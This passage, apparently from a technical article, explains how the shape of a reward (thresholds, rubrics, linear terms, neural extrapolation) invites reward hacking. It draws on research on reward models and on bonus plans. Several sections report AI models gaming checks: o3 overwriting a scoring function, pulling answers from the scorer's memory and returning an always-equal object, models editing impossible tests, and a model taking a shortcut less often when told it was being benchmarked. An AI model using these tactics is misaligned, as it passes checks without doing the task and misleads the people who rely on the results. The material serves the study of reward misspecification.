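A reward model learned as a decision tree is made entirely of thresholds. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an output's features, such as whether the altitude is below 50, and the results determine which leaf the output reaches. Each leaf has a single reward, so the score is constant within a leaf and can jump between leaves.

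*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) is an early controlled comparison of trees and neural networks as reward models. An agent flew a simulated aircraft in three tasks: joining another aircraft in formation (Follow), staying behind one that turned at random (Chase), and approaching a runway (Land). The 1,000 preferences between pairs of flights came from a known formula instead of a human judge. Because the formula was the true reward, the experimenters could calculate regret, the reward an agent lost by using the learned model instead of the formula, as a fraction of what a random policy would lose. A regret of 0 is as good as using the formula, and 1 is as bad as acting at random.

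| Task | Neural network | Tree with splits chosen to predict preferences | Tree with splits chosen to reduce variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

These are medians over ten repeats. The network did best on every task, and on Chase it slightly beat the formula, perhaps because the learned reward was easier for the agent to follow. The trees were furthest behind on Follow, whose true reward is linear, and closer on the other two, whose true rewards contain jumps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as the true reward becomes less linear. That makes sense, but they tested only three tasks and say the idea needs more experiments.

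Chase is the most informative task because they took its best tree apart. The true reward at each time step was

−( |distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50 )

The 17-leaf tree learned the altitude limit from very little data. Only four of the 200 training flights went below 50, for 30 time steps in total. But 49 preferences compared one of those flights with a flight through the neighbouring leaf, and the formula ranked the higher flight first every time. The resulting agent flew just above the limit and crossed it in 8 of 500 runs. This is threshold seeking but not an exploit, because flying higher doesn't increase the true reward either.

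The tree never learned the ideal distance of 20. Its lowest split on distance was at 43.3, so distance alone could not make it score 20 above 40. The agent still did well, with a regret just below zero. One reason must be that the missing threshold mattered little, since between 0 and 43.3 the penalty for distance error is at most 23.3 per step, compared with 100 for flying too low. Bewley and colleagues also point to other splits, such as a penalty for falling further behind, which may have guided the agent towards good positions.

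The experiment did not test whether trees resist exploitation. After each training flight, the experimenters compared it with earlier flights and rebuilt the tree, so a flight that exploited an error would have supplied evidence against that error. A reward model that stays fixed during training can't be corrected this way. The tree also contained what looks like an exploitable error. A leaf's reward is the average score of the flights that passed through it, weighted by the time they spent there. One leaf held a single time step from one of the best flights, at a distance of more than 73, so the tree assigned a high reward to a poor position. An optimiser that found a way to stay in that leaf would have collected the reward at every step. The agent apparently didn't, but it searched only 20 candidate action sequences at a time. The experimenters could find the faulty leaf by reading the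 tree, which would be much harder with a network.

### Bonus plans and pass marks

Bewley and colleagues did not test whether behaviour shifts when a threshold is moved. Studies of people come closer to such a test, because a bonus contract or a school regulation specifies the reward schedule exactly.

Paul Healy's 1985 paper *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* covers 94 large American companies and 1,527 company-years. The companies' bonus plans paid managers a share of profits above a floor, and some stopped paying more above a ceiling. Managers can shift reported profit between years through accruals, the accounting entries that make profit differ from cash flow. Among the 447 company-years under plans with both a floor and a ceiling, accruals lowered reported profit in 90% of those at the ceiling and 91% of those below the floor, but in only 54% of those in between.

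The result at the ceiling is what we would expect from a flat reward. More profit this year earns the manager nothing, so it is better to save it for a year when it will raise the bonus. The same reasoning applies below the floor, but the evidence there is weaker. Only 22 company-years fell below it. Robert Holthausen, David Larcker and Richard Sloan used confidential bonus data in their 1995 paper *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings*, and found the pattern at the ceiling but not at the floor. They thought Healy's method of sorting the company-years had probably produced his floor result. The bonus also rises gradually from zero at the floor, so there is no true jump there.

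A pass mark makes the reward jump at a single score. In 2002, a new US federal law began to judge schools by the share of pupils who scored above a proficiency mark. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach's 2010 paper *Left Behind by Design* compares Chicago fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002 with those who took it in 2001, before the law applied, adjusting for each child's third-grade scores. Scores rose in the middle of the range, but pupils in roughly the bottom fifth, who had little chance of reaching the mark, gained little or nothing.

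An earlier Chicago reform comes closer to showing what happens when a threshold moves. It judged schools by one mark but also required sixth-graders to reach a lower mark to move up a grade. Gains extended to weaker pupils in sixth grade than in fifth. Neal and Schanzenbach infer that teachers shifted their attention to pupils near whichever mark applied. Most of those pupils presumably did learn more, so the marks were not easy to fake, but they were too high for the weakest children.

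The analogy has limits. Managers can read their contracts and plan over several years, so one who expects to miss the floor may decide to lower that year's earnings further. Training updates a policy using only the rewards of outputs it has sampled. Schools are a closer match, since the weakest pupils gained little or nothing, much as the hardest prompts contribute nothing to GRPO. But those prompts contribute nothing because of how GRPO calculates advantages, whereas teachers chose where to spend their time. Both studies are also observational, and Healy could not separate the accruals that managers chose from those that business conditions imposed.

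### Rubrics as sums of small thresholds

Open-ended questions rarely have a single pass mark, so many developers now score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions when to see a doctor". Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s is the score on each criterion and w is its weight. They note that yes-or-no criteria are easy to add up but coarse. When every s is 0 or 1, the reward has one threshold per criterion, and an optimiser does best by meeting the criteria that give the most weight for the least effort. The reward is also flat below each threshold, so once one false statement has lost an answer the credit for accuracy, further false statements don't lower the reward.

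A language model usually decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score can go wrong in two ways. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call it verifier failure when the model credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. A rubric-design limitation occurs when the criteria favour a worse answer even if the model applies them correctly. As in the earlier cases, both problems let a policy pass without the intended quality, but a better verifier can fix only verifier failure.

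One study measured verifier failure by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The study took the criteria that the policy had newly passed since the previous checkpoint and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three models rejected. Under the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

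In 36% of the 53,447 errors, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In another 35%, the verifier credited something the answer had left unstated, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, in almost the same proportions. This pattern probably comes from asking the verifier for a yes or no. A partly met criterion has no score of its own, so the verifier has to round it up or down, and training rewards the policy wherever the verifier rounds up.

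Rubric design caused problems even with the strong verifier. On medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

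The likely reason is that presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, made up 90.2% of the rubric weight, while absence-based criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, made up 8.6%. An answer could fail every absence-based criterion and make up the loss by passing about a tenth more of the presence-based ones. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

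Mahmoud and colleagues call this correlational because they did not retrain with different weights. They also ran each configuration only once, and the models that gave the rubric-free verdicts may have biases, including one against long answers. But the opposed verdicts came from the same three judges, so a weak judge cannot explain the disagreement. The imbalance also appears in rubrics written by people, such as those physicians wrote for the medical benchmark HealthBench, where 76.1% of the weight is on presence. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer could mislead.

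Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created a jump in the reward by adding 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever the answer showed a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise, or a particular layout. They tried each feature on two datasets, giving eight training runs with the same bonus. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never did in the other two, perhaps because the feature was too rare in its answers to begin with.

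The onset came sooner when the feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training. Self-praise was associated with worse answers at first, and the policy took more than 450 steps to adopt it on both datasets. Larger bonuses brought the onset forward but hardly changed how fast the behaviour then spread. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whatever the bonus. Qwen3-4B produced that layout only 66% of the time even when prompted to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. These are only six runs of one small model, but they fit the idea that a jump in reward draws a policy to the passing outputs it can already produce.

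The damage also varied. On an instruction-following test, ordinary training raised the model's score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the policies that learned to use the favoured words or blessings still finished slightly above the untrained model, though they improved less than they should have.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

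Unit tests set a threshold that code either passes or fails, and code can pass in many ways. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, found during evaluations. When asked for a fast program to run on a graphics processor, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory and returned it. On another task, it returned an object that compares as equal to anything, including the right answer. It also replaced a scoring function with one that always reported success. Replacing the scoring function is tampering, but returning the always-equal object is an exploit, because the original check ran and passed it.

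METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Many HCAST tasks are pass-or-fail and none can score above 1, whereas several RE-Bench tasks keep rewarding better performance, such as faster code. So a pass mark is not necessary for this sort of cheating. METR's main explanation is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, although those tasks were also harder and ran in different software. The form of the score did affect detection. METR could look for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench, but a fraudulent pass on a pass-or-fail task gets the same score as an honest one, so METR needed another model to read the transcripts.

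None of these runs trained o3. METR treats them as evidence of what o3 had learned from similar scoring during earlier training, which is plausible but indirect. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) also measured cheating without training the models, so its evidence is indirect too. It altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3, and told models to follow the instructions. A solution that followed them would fail the altered tests, so every pass counted as cheating.

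On tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when a single expected value was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong value, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. These rates don't measure how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, where an honest pass is possible and often easier. Models also differed in how they got past the same kind of check. Claude models mostly tampered with the tests by editing them, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised the test cases, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined equality.

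Several simple changes reduced the cheating:

- Hiding the tests cut it almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks.
- Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but left the other methods available.
- On the short problems with contradictory tests, changing the prompt from one that asked GPT-5 to pass all the tests to one that told it to stop and report any faulty test cut its rate from 92% to 1%.
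- On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting models hand the task to a human cut the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, although it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

The handover option is interesting because a pass-or-fail check gives the same reward for correctly reporting that the task is impossible as for a failed attempt. Training only on such checks therefore doesn't teach a model to report impossible tasks.

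Later models have improved on tests of this kind. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged cheating, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that by December the security company Gray Swan had tested leading models in 25 scenarios and found cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers don't publish their training rewards in full, but all of them probably use pass-or-fail tests for code, so this wide spread must come largely from something other than the shape of the check.

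Low rates may also be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes an environment built to tempt models into a shortcut, which Claude Fable 5.2 took in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line at the start of the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

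## Linear rewards, which push to extremes

Unlike a threshold, a linear reward gives an optimiser no stopping point. Each extra unit adds the same amount of reward, so if the first unit is worth adding, the last one is too. This is why the optimiser in the worked example chose the maximum length of 20 under the linear reward.

A reward is linear in the features of an output if it is a weighted sum of them, such as 3 × explanation + 2 × examples. Researchers also call a policy's expected return linear, but they mean that it is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation. This holds for every reward function, even a nonlinear one. Both kinds of linearity lead to extremes, though an extreme policy need not produce extreme outputs.

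### Linear in what the policy does

For a policy that writes single responses, the expected reward is the sum of every possible response's probability times its reward. Doubling a response's probability doubles its contribution to the sum, whether the reward comes from a step function or a neural network.

When a policy acts over many steps, the occupancy measure takes the place of these probabilities. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

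η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The expected return is the sum of η(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions, where R is the reward.

Suppose an agent stays in one state and chooses among actions A, B and C at every step, with γ = 0.9. Its total occupancy is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it chooses uniformly at random, each action has an occupancy of 3.33. With rewards of 2 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C, the random policy has an expected return of 16.7, and always choosing B returns 30.

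The possible occupancies in this example form a triangle whose corners are the three policies that always take the same action. With more states and actions, the triangle becomes a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state.

A linear objective over a polytope always has a maximum at a corner. Any other point is a weighted average of corners, so its return is the same weighted average of the corners' returns, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

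A corner of the set of policies is a policy that always makes the same choice, though that choice need not be extreme. With the true reward of 10x − x² from the worked example, the best policy always writes an answer of length 5, which is far from either end of the range of lengths. A KL penalty is not linear in the probabilities, so it moves the optimum away from the corner and the policy keeps some variety.

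### Splitting a fixed budget

A reward that is linear in features can push outputs to an extreme. Suppose a policy has 1,000 words to divide between explanation and examples. Let a and b be the hundreds of words it gives to each, so a + b = 10. If the proxy reward is 3a + 2b, moving 100 words from examples to explanation always raises the reward by 1, so the optimiser writes only explanation. It would do the same if the weights were 2.01 and 2. Only the order of the weights matters, so a small error in estimating them can switch all 1,000 words from one use to the other.

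Now suppose the true reward is 3√a + 2√b. Each extra 100 words of explanation or examples then adds less than the last 100 words of the same kind. The best split is a/b = 9/4, where a few more words would add the same reward in either part. The table shows the results for four proxies, two of which have the weights the wrong way round.

| Proxy reward | Words of explanation | Words of examples | True reward |
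|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + 2b | 1,000 | 0 | 9.49 |
| 2a + 3b | 0 | 1,000 | 6.32 |
| 3√a + 2√b | 692 | 308 | 11.40 |
| 2√a + 3√b | 308 | 692 | 10.52 |

An even split, which ignores the weights, would have a true reward of 11.18, higher than the linear proxy achieves even with the right weights. Diminishing returns in the proxy restore the mixture and reduce the harm from mistakes. Swapping the weights lowers true reward by 0.88 with the curved proxy and by 3.17 with the linear one.

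### Features the proxy leaves out

Diminishing returns do not make the optimiser include a feature that the proxy omits. If the proxy counts only explanation, as √a, the optimiser still uses all 1,000 words for explanation and none for examples.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, the world has several attributes that a person values, and each attribute has a lower bound. The theorem makes three assumptions:

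- There is a resource limit, and raising any attribute uses up some of it.
- The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and it is continuous and strictly increasing in each of those.
- The optimiser reaches the highest possible proxy reward and settles at a single state.

Under these assumptions, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above that bound, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy reward, so the reward could not have been at its maximum.

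The argument applies to any strictly increasing proxy, including a square root or a linear score passed through a logistic cap. Linear rewards differ only in that they can also lead the optimiser to give nothing to a feature that the proxy does count, if that feature has a smaller weight. The theorem doesn't apply to a threshold. If the proxy gives a fixed reward for at least 500 words of explanation, the optimiser gains nothing by choosing explanation over examples, or examples over explanation, for the other 500 words.

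Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, the two easiest to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy's optimum is 7.07 for each of those two and zero for the others, a total of 14.1. Setting all four to 5 would give 20. Although the proxy is linear, its optimum splits resources evenly between the attributes it counts because the resource limit is curved. Linear rewards therefore produce all-or-nothing splits between the features they reward only when the trade-off between those features is also roughly linear.

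Omitted features need not do serious harm, since their lower bounds might be tolerable. A second theorem shows when they do. If moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible to reach or bad for the person, then fully optimising any incomplete proxy pushes true utility below any given level, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, when the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. Diminishing returns in the true reward thus make the extremes harmful, as in the budget example.

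The model's weakest assumption, when applied to language models, is that every attribute uses up resources. Courtesy adds a few words to an answer at most, so optimising a proxy that ignores courtesy may barely change how courteous the answers are. Training also usually stops well short of the highest possible proxy reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can avoid the harm by updating the proxy during optimisation. If the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, small increases in the proxy also increase true utility. The person must then change the proxy before other attributes come to matter more per unit. This works only if the optimiser wastes nothing. If the optimiser might destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in proxy reward, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

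### Why nearly every proxy can mislead

The second kind of linearity explains why almost any imperfect proxy is hackable over the set of all policies. Skalse and colleagues treat the proxy and the true reward as linear functions of the occupancy measure, so each has a direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two directions are the same, some direction raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A policy with room to move in every direction can take a small step that way.

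The only proxies an optimiser cannot exploit are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same return. Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward does not help, because switching between them can still raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

Mixing outputs at random is enough to produce a reversal. The step from the worked example scores lengths 1 and 2 at 12.5 and lengths 3 and 4 at 22.5, while their true rewards are 9, 16, 21 and 24, so it ranks no pair the wrong way round. But a policy that picks length 1 or length 3 with equal probability has an average proxy reward of 17.5 and an average true reward of 15. A policy that always writes length 2 has a proxy reward of 12.5 and a true reward of 16, so the proxy scores the worse policy higher.

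Without coin tosses, only four policies remain and the reversal disappears. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has an imperfect but safe proxy, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently.

The theorem about all policies holds whatever the form of either reward. Replacing a linear proxy with a step function, a decision tree or a neural network changes which policies the proxy overrates, and so can change which exploit appears, but some policy will still be overrated unless the new proxy happens to rank every policy correctly.

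The theorem shows only that hacking is possible, and it uses a strict definition of hackability. The coin-tossing policy counts against the step even though an optimiser would soon leave it for a mixture of lengths 3 and 4, the best two. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. A language model also has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so the policies it can represent may not be able to vary in every direction. In that case, the theorem does not establish whether the proxy is hackable.

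### Why the true reward rises before it falls

In many experiments the true reward improves for a while before it declines. Karwowski and colleagues explain this with the geometry of the polytope. In the earlier example of an agent with three actions, the rewards of 2 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C now serve as the proxy. The true rewards are 3, 2 and 0, so the proxy is wrong only about which of A and B is better. The optimiser starts from the random policy and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

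| Stage | Occupancy of A, B and C | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| C reaches zero | 4, 6, 0 | 26 | 24 |
| End | 0, 10, 0 | 30 | 20 |

At first the policy mostly reduces C, which both rewards rate worst, and the true return rises. When C reaches zero, the path hits an edge of the triangle and has to turn. The only way left to raise the proxy is to replace A with B, which lowers the true return. Gradually weakening a KL penalty gives a smoother path with the same shape. The true return peaks at about 21.9 when β is near 1, then falls towards 20.

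In general, if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true return must rise along the first part of the path. Karwowski and colleagues measure this angle after discarding differences between rewards that cannot affect the ranking of policies. Here the angle is about 38°. The path turns each time it reaches a new face of the polytope, and the true return may then begin to fall. After each turn the proxy gains less per unit of distance, so the path points less in the proxy's direction and the true return is more likely to fall.

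To see how common this is, they generated small random problems, including grids, trees and networks of up to 512 states, and blended pairs of random reward functions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, out of 30,400 data points. This figure depends on how they generated the problems, so it does not measure how often real training runs go wrong. Still, the fall was common in problems that were not designed to produce it, although most of the imperfect proxies did not lead to one.

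They also derive a rule for stopping in time. It requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards. The optimiser stops as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in occupancy) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction)

In the example, the proxy's direction has length 2.16, and with θ at 38° the right-hand side is about 1.34. The left-hand side falls from 2.16 on the first stretch to 0.71 on the second, so the rule stops the optimiser at the turn, where the true return is 24.

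The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it stops the optimiser whenever any true reward within the angle might be about to fall. If the proxy had been perfect in the example, the same θ would have stopped the optimiser at the same point, leaving it 4 short of the maximum reward of 30. In the experiments, early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. The guarantee doesn't hold if the bound is too small, and both the angle and the distances would be hard to estimate for a language model.

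### The last layer of a neural reward model

A neural reward model is not linear in the text it scores, but its last step is the weighted sum of features described earlier:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of features (the final hidden state), w is the list of weights in the output layer (the reward head), and b is a constant. An optimiser cannot set h directly and has to find text that produces it. But if longer responses shift h in a consistent direction, and w points partly the same way, length acts like an extra term added to the score. (The layers beneath can also extrapolate in straight lines, for different reasons.)

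Even a small term of this kind has a large effect under a weak KL penalty. Suppose each extra 100 words adds 0.1 to the score, and β is 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Compared with the reference policy, the optimal policy raises the odds of a response over an equally good one that is 100 words shorter by a factor of about 12. For a 200-word difference, the factor is about 148.

The linear head also makes such a term easy to subtract. Let p be a direction of length 1 along which h moves as responses get longer. One can remove the part of h that lies along p, or the part of w that does. Both give the same scores, because

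w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used the first approach on five reward models. They found the direction for length by comparing the average hidden states of concise and wordy correct answers to the same school mathematics questions. Removing this direction from an older model based on DeBERTa cut the correlation between length and reward on a general benchmark from 0.611 to 0.067.

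Several newer models, trained on data chosen to discourage wordiness, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. For one of these, removing the direction raised the correlation slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, which was the right correction for a model that undervalued long answers.

The method also worked when the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions. Among answers to the same question, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of chosen answers that were correct rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the length bias had not reduced accuracy much. For a broader set of prompts, Fein and colleagues estimated a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so a single direction may not represent length for every kind of prompt.

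Removing a direction also reduced the models' bias against answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure", but it did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without making the models agree less with users who were right, or doing other damage. The reward models also slightly favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models, which Fein and colleagues consider too entangled with content for a simple linear fix.

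### Editing the reward head

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) took the second route in *HARVE* and edited w. They built pairs of answers of about the same length, in which the worse answer had a specific flaw, such as a fake citation or a missing caveat. For each reward model, they chose the three or four kinds of flaw it handled worst and took the pairs on which it had preferred the flawed answer. They averaged the difference between the hidden states in those pairs to get one direction for each kind of flaw. After the edit, eight reward models preferred the better answer 21.1 percentage points more often on the targeted flaws, though the figures for the individual models average 24.0.

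Removing only a shared style direction lowered the success rate on targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, and removing only the rest of each flaw's direction raised it by 5.3 points. Removing the full directions raised it by 16.7 points, more than the two separate changes combined, so the flaws did not behave like a single added term.

Weaknesses that the edit did not target remained. After editing, one model still preferred the better answer only 55.3% of the time when the other was off topic. Its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 24.3% to 19.9%.

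HARVE's edits also went further than a projection. HARVE subtracts α times the part of w that lies along the chosen directions, and α ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so the edits reversed the sign of that part instead of only removing it. At 2.5, the new head penalises features along those directions 1.5 times as strongly as the old head rewarded them. An optimiser might exploit this reversed bias, but no policy was trained against the edited models in the experiments.

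### When one bias replaces another

The budget example suggests what could go wrong in training. Setting the weight on explanation to zero would send all 1,000 words to examples, which have the next largest weight, so the answer would still be unbalanced.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Reward Bias Substitution* when they trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO against a neural reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. As the penalty increased, the average response fell from 204 tokens to 170. The model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy did not measurably change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy unchanged.

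Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedging takes words, and that reward models already favour confident answers. Comparing runs with and without the penalty shows that it caused both the small rise in confidence and the large drop in accuracy. But the rise in confidence may not have caused the drop in accuracy, since a strong push towards brevity could have hurt accuracy directly.

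Testing the reward model on a fixed set of responses can miss this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues measure a bias as the coefficient of a feature in the best linear approximation to the score. That coefficient depends on the responses used, and training moves the policy towards different ones. They prove that no measurement on the fixed set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers the true reward, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. Their proof uses four reference policies for which every measurement on the set is the same, but training against the same corrected reward leads to a different kind of outcome for each.

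An earlier correction for length shows the problem. When Lamparth and colleagues retested it on five reward models, the average size of the correlation between length and reward across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, which best-of-n chooses between, four of the five models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and three of these had a stronger length bias than before. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward, then measuring the features the correction did not target. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed.

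In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained policies against edited reward heads. Their method learns one edit for each of several features, including length, confidence and sycophancy, and applies the edits that most affect scores on a given dataset. Across five reward models, it raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests of bias. The largest gain was on pairs in which people had preferred the answer with the less favoured style, where accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, about chance level.

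GRPO training raised a Qwen3-4B policy's average answer length from 274 words to 331 under the original reward model and to 285 under the edited one. A separate language model judged the policy's answers slightly better and less sycophantic after training on the edited reward. A Llama policy trained on the edited reward gave shorter answers of about the same judged quality. The evaluation after training covered quality, wordiness and sycophancy, but did not separately measure expressed confidence or factual accuracy, the two features that had changed under the length penalty.

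## Neural reward models beyond their training data

A linear reward rises without end because its designer chose a straight line. A neural network can bend to fit almost any pattern in its training data, but beyond those data it often continues in a straight line too. The joined-up segments from the worked example, for instance, are the same function as this small neural network:

2 + 7·max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 2) − 2·max(0, x − 3)

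Beyond x = 3, its slope never changes.

### Why the outermost pieces have no end

The function max(0, z) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, passes the result on if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. Within a region of inputs where the same units stay on, every layer computes only weighted sums plus constants, and combining these layers gives another weighted sum plus a constant. The network is therefore linear within each such region and can bend only where a unit switches on or off, as the network above does at 0, 2 and 3.

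A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so it has finitely many regions. Each region is convex, so a straight path cannot leave one and come back to it later. A straight path that goes on forever must therefore enter some region and stay there. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that if we scale up a classifier's input along almost any direction, the network's confidence in one of the classes approaches 100%. The theorem requires that no region gives two classes exactly the same slopes, which should hold for nearly every trained network.

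A reward model produces one score instead of one per class, but the geometry is the same. Far enough along any straight path, the score is a + bt, where t is the distance travelled, so it rises forever, falls forever or stays flat. If it rises, the Bradley-Terry formula eventually predicts with probability close to 1 that a person would prefer the distant output to any given ordinary one.

This argument does not establish how far away the last bend is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that the network's output straightens out quickly. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting with extremely wide layers and tiny training steps. The gap between the slope along the path and its final value shrinks like 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. In experiments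 with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line always explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range.

Whether the straight line creates an exploit depends on the true reward. If each extra unit of a feature helps less than the last, as with length in the worked example, the true reward falls below the line and the network overrates outputs beyond the training data. If each extra unit helps more than the last, the network underrates those outputs, and an optimiser is less likely to select them.

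How well the network extrapolates also depends on its training data. Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, the network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When they restricted some features to one sign, the errors outside the data became much larger. Preference data probably also leave out many combinations of features, such as long, well-organised answers that are wrong throughout.

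### Smoother units also diverge

Most current language models use smoother units than ReLU. A common one is GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The output is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. Since a single GELU unit levels off on one side, we might expect a network of them to do the same.

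Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, found that a neural network usually does not keep following the function it was fitted to outside the range of its training data. They fitted x² between −3 and 3 with a network of 64 GELU units. The input had a positive weight in 34 units, whose outputs grew as x increased, and a negative weight in the other 30, whose outputs grew as x decreased. Far outside the training range, the network's slope settled at +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, when the correct value was 40,000.

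Of 15 such networks with between 4 and 128 units, 14 diverged on both sides. The other had only positive input weights, and its output returned to a constant on the left. A network of sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, stayed bounded, but its plateaus of about 20 and 23 were far from 9, the value at the edge of the data. These networks were small, with a single input and no normalisation. Rocha and colleagues claim divergence only for networks with unbounded output and no normalisation.

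### Models that level off

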